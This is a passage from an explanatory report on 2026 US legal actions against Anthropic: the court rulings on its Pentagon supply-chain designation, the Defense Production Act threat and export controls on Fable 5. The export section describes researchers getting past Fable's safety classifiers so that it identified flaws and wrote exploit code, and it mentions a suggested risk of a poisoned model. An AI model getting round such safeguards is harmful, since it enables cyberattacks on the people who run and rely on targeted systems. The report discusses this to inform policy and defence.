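The Pentagon had also missed required steps. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss milder measures, and the under secretary for intelligence had not assessed the risk. Government lawyers called these errors harmless. Lin answered that an error is harmless only if it clearly had no effect on the decision, and that nobody could know what Hegseth would have done if he had received a proper assessment.

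Finally, Lin found the designation arbitrary, largely because the stated reasons looked like a pretext. Michael finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The only document offered in support that predated the announcement was a contractor's due-diligence report, written two days after Hegseth's ultimatum. Lin found no evidence in it of the claimed risks. The government cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court allowed an official to begin with a preferred outcome, but the agency in that case had then spent six weeks on its decision.

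Judges reviewing an agency's decision normally read only the agency's own file. Lin made an exception for the "very close" email because it was evidence of bad faith, but added that she would have reached the same result without it.

### The claims Anthropic lost

Anthropic argued, relying on the steel-seizure case *Youngstown*, that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin rejected this claim, writing that Anthropic had mentioned procurement statutes only in passing and had not shown that the president clearly lacked constitutional authority to give such an order. She ruled against the order because it was retaliation carried out without due process. Her judgment therefore leaves open whether a president could exclude a supplier from the whole government for a better reason and with a fair hearing.

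Anthropic also lost some or all of its claims against some agencies. The court ruled that the Pentagon and eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had imposed a sanction on Anthropic without legal authority. It rejected that claim against five others, including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services, which had taken only interim steps. The Federal Reserve Board and a few other bodies had done nothing, and they won on every claim.

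### The D.C. Circuit's order of 8 April

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the Section 4713 exclusion while the court reviewed it. The court refused in an unsigned four-page opinion. It called the legal questions "novel and difficult", found almost no precedent on them and left them for later. It based its decision on which side would suffer more if the interim ruling proved wrong.

The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover, but they thought the harm was limited and quoted Amodei as evidence. He had publicly reassured customers on 5 March that the "vast majority" would be unaffected. He had also told his staff that people saw them as "the heroes" and that Anthropic's app was second in the app store. The judges weighed this limited harm against the burden of making the armed forces keep an unwanted supplier during a war. They found no sign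 that the exclusion had silenced Anthropic, so at this stage they treated its free-speech claim as another claim about money.

They also told both sides to answer three questions:

- Did the court have jurisdiction? The statute allows review only of "covered procurement actions", such as barring a supplier from a contract.
- Had the Pentagon actually taken any such action against Anthropic?
- Could Anthropic affect how its models worked, before or after delivering them?

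If the answer to either of the first two questions had been no, the case might have ended without a ruling on Hegseth's reasons. The court decided the merits, so it evidently accepted that it could hear the challenge. The third question mattered more. Anthropic's strongest fact was that it could not alter a model after delivery, but it plainly shapes a model beforehand through training. At the hearing on 19 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

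### The ruling of 25 September

Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, upheld the exclusion. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, appointed by the first President Bush, dissented, so the panel did not divide along party lines.

Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for applying those words to Claude, citing the restrictions trained into it and the Pentagon's uncertainty about how it would behave. On this reading, a supplier can be a supply-chain risk even if it is entirely open about its product's restrictions and wishes the government no harm.

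The text gives the majority some support. The 2010 law used the word "adversary", but Congress chose "any person" for the 2018 law. A commander whose software will not carry out an order also faces the same problem whether its maker acted from malice or from principle. But the acts listed before "otherwise manipulate", such as sabotage, sound hostile, and judges often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in line with the items before it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

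The majority's reading is also very broad. Developers of frontier models commonly train them to refuse some requests, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind. If such refusals are enough to justify exclusion, the Pentagon could use this law to exclude almost any AI supplier, and would choose among them based on which ones it trusted. The majority might answer that Congress wanted the secretary to judge trust. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that Katsas considered it the secretary's responsibility to balance the risks of a new technology.

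Anthropic's constitutional claims failed too. On due process, the majority held that the Pentagon had notified the company promptly and then given it a fair chance to contest the exclusion. *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), published in Reason by the law professor Eugene Volokh, reproduces the passage on speech. The majority agreed that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy and that exclusion was a serious penalty, but found no causal link between them. The Pentagon had given Anthropic the $200 million agreement even though the company had argued for limits on AI since its founding. It kept negotiating after Amodei published his essay in January, and acted only when the talks broke down. The judges gave little weight to the insults in Hegseth's post because such language is seldom a sound basis for judging whether an official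 act is lawful, and because the post was mainly about the contract term Anthropic had refused.

The timeline is good evidence that advocacy alone did not provoke the Pentagon, but it is less helpful about the final week. Amodei refused the term and criticised the Pentagon in the same public statement on 26 February, so the dates cannot show whether Hegseth was punishing the refusal or the criticism. Michael's memorandum is better evidence, and it partly supports both courts. He named Anthropic's contract terms first, then said that the company's conduct in the press had made the risk worse.

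Reason reports that Henderson concluded that the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide whether it was retaliation. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic *did* meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. That would be a strange reason to dissent, so the summary is probably missing a "not".

### Where the rulings differ, and why

| Issue | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority | Main source of the difference |
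|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who might act covertly | "Any person", including a supplier open about its limits | The statutes |
| Evidence needed | A concrete reason to suspect sabotage | Doubt about whether Claude would perform as needed | The statutes and deference |
| Motive | Punishing public criticism | Refusal of an essential contract term | How each court read the evidence, and the wider measures before Lin |
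| Warning | The Pentagon had to give it first | Prompt notice afterwards was enough | Deference, and the emergency route in Section 4713 |
| Required steps | The Pentagon skipped several | Hegseth stayed within his authority | Partly the statutes: the intelligence assessment is a Section 3252 requirement |
| Outcome | Posts' directives and designation set aside | Exclusion upheld | All of the above |

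The two readings of the statutes could both be correct, since a company might be "any person" without being an "adversary". The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile, because the same First and Fifth Amendments apply in both courts.

The courts disagreed about speech partly because they were reviewing different sets of government actions. The D.C. Circuit reviewed one exclusion from Pentagon supply, which the refusal of a contract term could plausibly explain. Lin also reviewed a ban at agencies with no military role and an order to contractors to drop Anthropic altogether. A failed negotiation with the Pentagon does not explain why the federal personnel office should stop using Claude. The courts also described the burden of proof differently, which can decide a case when the evidence is mixed. In the passage Volokh quotes, Anthropic had to prove that its speech caused the exclusion.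 Under Lin's test, once Anthropic had shown that speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have acted anyway.

The remaining difference between the rulings is mostly about deference to the government, which both courts said they owed. In April the D.C. Circuit cited *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), in which the Supreme Court upheld Trump's travel ban, for the rule that judges do not lightly override national-security judgments. Lin cited *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the government also won, for the rule that security concerns do not allow judges to give up their role. She treated deference as applying to reasoned predictions, and she found little reasoning to defer to. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted the Pentagon's uncertainty as a reason in itself. That standard is easier to meet, since a customer can nearly always say it is uncertain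 about a frontier model.

Even the government's supporters do not ask courts for unlimited deference. Thayer, for example, criticised Lin's judgment but agreed with her that the government must not be able to end judicial review by invoking "national security".

The D.C. Circuit's decision on advance notice seems hard to reconcile with its ruling in *Hesai*, at least as Lin describes it. Section 4713 allows delayed notice in an emergency, but following a statute does not automatically satisfy the Constitution, and there was little evidence of an emergency. Winning this point might not have helped Anthropic much, though. In *Hesai*, the court sent the decision back to the Pentagon without cancelling it, so Hesai stayed on the list while officials reconsidered.

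### What is still in force and what is pending

After both rulings, the Pentagon may still refuse to buy from Anthropic and may bar Pentagon contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. The 180-day deadline for officials to remove Anthropic's products from Pentagon systems passed at the beginning of September, more than three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled.

The wider measures have no legal force while Lin's judgment stands. Contractors may use Claude for their other customers, and civilian agencies may not carry out Trump's order. An agency can still stop using Claude for an ordinary reason such as price, and if the real reason were the president's post, that would be hard to prove.

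On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court (*en banc*). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors, without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". Anthropic also argues that the Pentagon skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court precedent, the circuit's own precedent and Lin's judgment. The conflict with Lin's judgment is the least useful of these arguments, because a district judge's ruling does not bind an appeals court. Former defence secretary Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians filed in support, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

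The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings favourable to the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and appeals courts deny most such petitions. But the split panel and the lack of precedent make rehearing more likely here than in most cases. If the full court declines, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

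The government's Ninth Circuit appeal concerns only the March injunction. Both sides agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled, which it has now done. The government would have to appeal the final judgment of August separately. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) predicted that the government would contest that judgment, but it is unclear whether the government has filed an appeal.

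### What a court can order

Lin could cancel a punishment and forbid the government to repeat it, but she could not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or to accept Anthropic's two limits from any supplier. The lawsuit also made Michael's memorandum public, so anyone, including Anthropic, could test its claims.

Neither court had to decide whether AI is reliable enough to choose targets or how much surveillance of Americans the law should allow. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit as *amici curiae*, outsiders who can offer arguments but cannot ask for an order of their own. Courts can sometimes order an agency to carry out a duty Congress has given it, but Congress has not given any agency a duty to keep frontier models safe. People who fear surveillance by AI would also struggle to sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty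 International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups who feared government wiretapping could not sue, because they could not show that the government was about to listen to them.

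## Compelling a company under the Defense Production Act

In February, Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make Anthropic supply Claude on his terms. Congress passed the Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the government could direct American industry toward military production. The Act originally gave the president seven sets of powers, but Congress let four expire in 1953, including the powers to requisition property and to set wages and prices, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Without the requisition power, the Act does not explicitly let the government seize a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model.

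The Defense Production Act has three remaining parts. Title III lets the government pay companies to expand production, through loans, purchases and subsidies. Title I lets the president order companies to supply goods or services, and Title VII lets him demand information. An AI developer can turn down a subsidy, but wilfully refusing a valid order under Title I or Title VII is a crime.

### Orders to supply and demands for information

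Title I gives the president two powers. The first is the priority order. Under the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, the president may put a contract ahead of all others if he considers it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", and may make any capable company accept it. The second is allocation, which lets him decide who gets a material, service or facility and on what conditions. During the Korean War the government used allocation to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories.

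| Power | What the government must find | What the company must do | Maximum penalty for wilful refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order (Title I) | The order is necessary or appropriate to promote national defence, and the company can fill it | Accept the order and fill it before others | $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both |
| Allocation (Title I) | Allocation is necessary or appropriate to promote national defence | Supply the chosen customers on the stated conditions | The same |
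| Information (Title VII) | The information is necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act | Report, keep records, admit inspectors, testify under oath | The same |

Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the marketplace, the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the military cannot otherwise get it without causing real hardship to civilian buyers. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes this requirement as a condition on Title I in general. The statute's wording is narrower, so the requirement would probably not have protected Anthropic from an order addressed to it alone.

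A $10,000 fine is negligible for a frontier developer, but its executives might care a good deal about the prospect of prison. The Act also protects a company from being sued for damages if complying with a government order makes it late with another customer's work.

### In force until 11 December 2026

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times. The last defence authorisation act moved the expiry date to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A stopgap spending bill then moved it to 11 December (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The House cleared the bill, including the extension, on 1 September (American Subcontractors Association, *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*), and it became law the next day.

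In the first days of December 2026, the Act was in force and was due to expire about a week later. Congress usually renews it, but let it lapse from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. During a lapse, the president cannot issue new priority or allocation orders but can still demand information, because the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* extends that power for two years after the rest of the Act ends.

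### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden used only the information power. Section 4.2 of his October 2023 executive order covered any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than any publicly known model had used at the time. The company had to report to the Commerce Department its training plans, who held the model's weights, how it protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which experts try to make a model do harm.

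Title VII allows the government to demand information only to enforce or administer the Act. Biden's order plausibly met that test, because the government cannot decide whether to place defence orders for AI, or judge whether foreign spies might steal what it wants to buy, without knowing what the industry has built. But a safety test on a model that the government has no plan to order is only loosely related to that purpose, and Republicans called the reporting duty overreach. No court had ruled on the question when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

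The duty gave officials information that no other law entitled them to. The public got much less, because the Act keeps most information collected this way confidential, so an official who read an alarming test result could not have published it freely.

### Three things the Pentagon could have demanded

The best-known legal analysis of Hegseth's threat, Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), appeared a day after the threat. Rozenshtein assumed that Hegseth meant Title I and argued that the legal outcome depends on exactly what the Pentagon demands. He later supported Anthropic in court, which makes his concessions to the government more notable.

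The Pentagon could have required Anthropic to serve its requests for the existing product before those of other customers. Officials regularly use such priority orders, including for software and computing services, and Rozenshtein considers this authority well established. A priority order would not have helped in this dispute, because the Pentagon was not complaining about slow service.

The Pentagon mainly wanted Claude without Anthropic's two contractual limits. Government lawyers could have argued that a model with the same weights and abilities is the same product, whatever the contract says. They could then have relied on the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. Anthropic could have replied that the limits were part of the service, and that it didn't sell a version without them to anyone.

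The Commerce Department's rules give Anthropic some support. A company may reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for an item the company does not supply. However, the department can override both exceptions. Doing so would have brought a second department into the decision, though one also led by a member of Trump's cabinet. Bullock, whose work on the Act Rozenshtein cites, thought that neither side had a "slam dunk". Rozenshtein leans slightly towards the government because the allocation power is so broadly worded.

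That breadth is largely untested. James Baker, a former chief judge of the highest military appeals court, found that presidents have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War. A court asked to apply it to a software licence would have few precedents to follow.

The Pentagon might also have ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude without the restrictions built into the model itself. This looks much more like making a new product. Some agencies believe the Act lets them demand goods a company does not normally make, but Baker argues that Congress would have clearly granted that power if it had meant to.

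The major questions doctrine strengthens his objection. Under it, the Supreme Court expects clear words from Congress before letting the executive claim a power of great economic or political importance. Rozenshtein points out that the court had recently used the doctrine against Trump's emergency tariffs. The government can answer that the Act is openly about directing the economy, so Congress plainly meant to authorise some compulsion. It can also cite the Act's definition of services, which includes developing a critical technology item. But neither passage mentions making a company redesign a product against its own judgement.

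A similar dispute arose in 2015 and 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request because Congress had chosen not to give the government that power. The Defense Production Act is a better basis because it expressly authorises compulsion. Anthropic would also have had a weakness because it already trained a separate version of Claude for national-security customers, so the government could have described further retraining as work the company does anyway.

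An order to retrain a model also raises a free-speech question that a change in contract terms mostly avoids. If decisions about how a model should answer are editorial choices, an order to remove its restrictions forces the company to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court gave this argument some support in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which recognised some decisions by social-media platforms about what to show users as protected expression. But several justices doubted that the principle extends to every algorithm, and scholars disagree about whether training a model counts as speech at all. The government could also argue that software for choosing targets is a tool, and that nobody would read its output as Anthropic's opinion.

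An order changing Anthropic's terms has the strongest legal support, but it would have helped the Pentagon least. Anthropic could not enforce those terms on military networks anyway, so the order would have removed a contractual obstacle without changing how the software behaved. The D.C. Circuit majority later emphasised restrictions trained into Claude, which only the third and most doubtful kind of order would have reached.

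To avoid criminal liability, Anthropic would probably have complied under protest and immediately asked a court for a temporary order. But a threat can work without a court case, since, as Baker observes, officials can sometimes get what they want merely because a power might exist. The threat did not work here, and the Pentagon turned to the supply-chain risk designation.

### Whether a supplier can be both indispensable and dangerous

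Rozenshtein finds Hegseth's two threats hard to reconcile, because excluding a supplier implies that it is dangerous, while compelling it implies that the armed forces cannot do without its product.

The Pentagon's best reply is that dependence on a supplier can be the danger. A country that gets all its rare-earth metals from an unfriendly supplier is at risk because it needs them so badly. The Pentagon might likewise have thought Claude essential because of its capabilities, and Anthropic risky because the company might withhold it. The Pentagon could have dealt with that risk by compelling Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have taken away the company's choice, or by excluding Anthropic, which would have ended the dependence. Hegseth presented these as alternatives, so he did not have to carry out both at once.

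This reply is convincing if the Pentagon feared only a refusal, but much less so if it feared sabotage, as government lawyers later suggested when they said Anthropic might poison a future version of its software. A company under compulsion would still train that version, and would have more reason to resent the Pentagon. The Pentagon could promise to test everything before installing it, but if testing would make a compelled supplier's software safe enough, it is hard to see why it could not do the same for a willing supplier's.

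### The reported threat to Nvidia's board

In November 2026 the Act came up in an argument about who should run Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive after reports of a relationship with a person suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that the person was a Chinese agent. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, eleven days after he left.

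The Washington Post then reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that Hegseth, his deputy Steve Feinberg and other officials had discussed using the Act to pressure Nvidia's board. The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* explains that the president cannot use the Act to appoint a private company's managers. An unnamed administration official suggested that the government could instead apply pressure indirectly, by making Nvidia move production to military projects that would earn it less money.

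The Pentagon denies this. One of its officials told Cook (2026), in *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*, that the conversations "never happened" and that none of Hegseth, Feinberg or Michael had proposed this. Both accounts come from unnamed sources, and no order under the Act is publicly known. Trump did intervene openly, saying he had "convinced" the board to take Huang back, but he could have done that without mentioning the Act.

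If the report is accurate, officials considered threatening a lawful kind of order for a purpose the Act does not cover. An actual order would have had to promote national defence, and Nvidia could have argued in court that the defence rationale was a pretext, as Anthropic successfully did before Judge Lin. A private warning to directors would have been much harder to challenge, because it might leave no written reasons for a judge to examine, and a board that gave in would have little interest in suing. Even if the administration sincerely believed that Nvidia needed Huang to stay ahead of China, the Act gives the president power over the company's production, not its choice of chief executive.

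### Using the Act to protect the public

*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the security of frontier developers as its own responsibility instead of leaving it to private business. A foreign government that steals a model's weights gets the model without the safeguards its developer maintains, and people who never did business with that developer may be harmed. No company has to pay for all of that damage, so each may spend less on security than the country needs.

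The Act could help in several ways, all of which could begin without a new law. Officials could use Title VII to restore Biden's reporting duty and extend it to serious incidents, such as a model breaking into another organisation's computers. They could send inspectors to check how a developer guards its weights. Under Title I they could put a developer's order for security equipment ahead of other orders, and Title III money could pay for some of that equipment.

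An order to adopt particular security measures would be harder to justify. Title I was written for the supply of goods and services, and a developer that secures its own model weights isn't supplying either. Officials could try to make better security a condition of an allocation order, but they would be stretching the same statutory language that Hegseth needed for his demands. The major questions doctrine would apply even if their intentions were good.

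Critics object to how much discretion the Act gives the president. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), Grabow, of the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it a general-purpose tool of economic intervention and says presidents of both parties have used it to subsidise industries they favour. Recent uses of the Act partly support this. Biden used it for clean energy and baby formula, and Trump used it in April 2026 for natural gas. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported in October that the latest money was going to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. The Pentagon also used the Act in 2025 to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, a mining company, although the Act does not expressly mention buying shares.

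Most of these examples involve Title III, and subsidising a favoured company is a different kind of abuse from ordering an unwilling one to comply under threat of prosecution. The examples show how loosely presidents interpret "national defense", but not that presidents often misuse Title I. The threat to Anthropic is better evidence on that point. In less than two and a half years, one administration used the Act to ask developers whether their models were safe, and the next threatened to use it to remove limits that a developer had partly justified on safety grounds.

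The DPA Modernization Act, a House bill that a committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026, would reduce some of this discretion. It would extend the DPA to 2031 and allow Title I orders only in response to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Under that rule, Trump could have backed up Hegseth's threat only if an existing declaration covered it or he first declared a new emergency that did. The restraint is modest because presidents can declare national emergencies themselves, but they would have to give a public reason. The bill would also raise the maximum fine for ignoring a demand for information to $100,000, according to the Congressional Research Service, but it would not require any president to make such a demand of an AI developer.

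## Export-control orders and government review before release

Officials can use the Defense Production Act to make a company supply its product, and export-control law to stop it from supplying foreigners. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department applied export-control law to Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary government review of frontier models before release. The two measures are legally separate, but critics argue that no developer who saw what happened to Anthropic would dare to decline a review, and that the government now effectively licenses frontier models.

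### What counts as exporting a model

The current export-control statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use an item. A company may need a licence before sending any of these out of the United States, depending on the item, the destination and the customer.

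Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the rule on "deemed exports", under which releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, a chip company in Texas that shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa has exported them to India. The reasoning is that people take knowledge home with them. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

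These rules fit a model's weights fairly well, because weights are files that someone can copy and take away. But users of a commercial model hardly ever receive its weights. They send a prompt over the internet to computers that run the model, and get text back. BIS had long treated this as a service outside its rules. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS advisory opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, which held that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026.

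BIS usually sets its controls by publishing rules, but it can also privately notify a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, often before publishing a wider rule. The method is fast and doesn't alert the buyer, but other companies cannot read the rule or learn whether it might apply to them next.

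### The letter of 12 June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went to the public, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had tried to break Fable's safeguards. Pakistan Today's *US blocks Anthropic AI exports over security fears* (2026), which draws on Reuters, reports that the government had then approved the release, but the only source for this is an unnamed person close to Anthropic.

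At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to News Times (2026), which cites a copy seen by Bloomberg, the letter required the company to obtain an individual licence before exporting either model, including by deemed export, until further notice. The restriction covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach.

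Americans could still lawfully use both models, but Anthropic switched them off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company did this because the order took effect immediately and there was no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Asking about citizenship at sign-up would not have solved the problem, because many people use a model through their employer's software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a customer could itself be making a deemed export if a foreign employee or contractor used a controlled model, even indirectly through an automated tool.

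### The evidence of danger

Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. He gave no facts to support it. Officials told Anthropic orally that they believed someone had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, meaning to get past its safeguards.

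Fable's main safeguard against being used for hacking is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block it if it looks dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that getting slightly past them would still not produce anything harmful. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that got past the classifiers. In response to these prompts, Fable identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

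Anthropic replied that none of this required Fable. It gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but they are specific enough for others to repeat. If the results are right, keeping Fable from Chinese intelligence did little to keep this particular technique from them, because a Chinese company already offered a model capable of it.

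The government may have been more worried about what the jailbreak implied than about the flaws it exposed. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using what Anthropic calls the most effective hacking model in existence. If one team could get past them at one point, another might get much further. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, that someone would likely find a universal jailbreak eventually, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Officials may also have had intelligence they could not publish. But they have not publicly made either argument in any detail, and Anthropic warned that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop almost all new releases in the industry.

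Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack, and how easy they are to find. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first if Anthropic's tests are right. It might score higher on ease of use, because Anthropic says it essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. People who defend computer systems routinely make the same request, which helps explain why more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts wrote to Lutnick on 14 June asking him to lift the restrictions.

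Just Security asked why the government had singled out Anthropic, and reported speculation that the company's quarrel with the Pentagon was the reason. Two weeks later officials also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, which suggests that they were worried about powerful models in general. But the order to Anthropic carried criminal penalties and came after its launch, while OpenAI got a request before its launch.

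### The disputed legal basis

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The 2018 act allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and an export-control specialist told Reuters that the department had never used that power in this way. A BIS regulation also allows "is informed" letters when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military-intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gives the department some factual basis for finding such a risk, given the models' reported hacking abilities.

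The regulation concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreigner, so a Canadian accountant needed the same permission as a Russian intelligence officer. The government could argue that a ban on a few nationalities would be easy to evade, because spies use false identities and operate through friendly countries. That might justify a wide control as policy, but the department would still need the regulation to authorize it.

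A more basic objection is that using a model may not be an export. The Harvard Law Review essay cites BIS's explanation in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. Someone chatting with Fable never sees its weights, design or source code. The government would probably point to distillation, which can transfer some of a model's abilities to a rival that asks it huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese companies do this. The essay responds that engineers can similarly work backwards, with much effort, from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs.

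Rozenshtein has suggested that the government could instead treat some of a model's answers as controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to make a controlled item. This avoids the problem of release, because users plainly receive the answers. But Lutnick's letter named the two models and didn't mention particular answers. The letter's legal basis was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, though they were a tiny fraction of the people it affected.

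Congress was meanwhile considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers think BIS lacks this power. The bill is some evidence of that, but members of Congress also write bills to settle doubts about powers an agency may already have.

The procedure was also disputed. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether his department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as they believed the statute requires. They also asked whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, and who would decide when access could return. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee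 in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

No judge had ruled on the controls by the time they ended. Anthropic, which was already suing the government over its exclusion by the Pentagon, complied and negotiated. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority and restricted informational material. Such cases are difficult to bring because the 2018 act exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, including the usual court review. A challenger generally has to show that officials went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution. Once the government withdraws an order, it can also argue that a court has nothing left to decide.

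### How access returned

The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic announced that a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure could use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls on both models, and the public could use Fable 5 again on 1 July, nineteen days after losing access.

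Lutnick confirmed this on X. He described two weeks of work with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). Anthropic wrote that the partial return of Mythos 5 had followed "the US government's approval", although the administration maintains that it does not approve releases.

Anthropic made one technical change: it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. As a result, Fable now refuses more innocent coding requests. Anthropic adds that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's account of their view, but if it is accurate about the old safeguards, experts in Lutnick's own department held a view that was hard to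 reconcile with his order.

The company also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials earlier access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign its own staff to help test them.
- It will quickly report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its intelligence on attackers before publishing it.
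- It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint security research.
- It will work towards a common voluntary standard for the industry.

Anthropic says these partly restate what it was already doing, and does not describe them as a condition for getting Fable back. Its post leaves unclear whether the government would have lifted the controls without them. After the controls ended, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on which other partners could have Mythos 5.

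### Executive Order 14409

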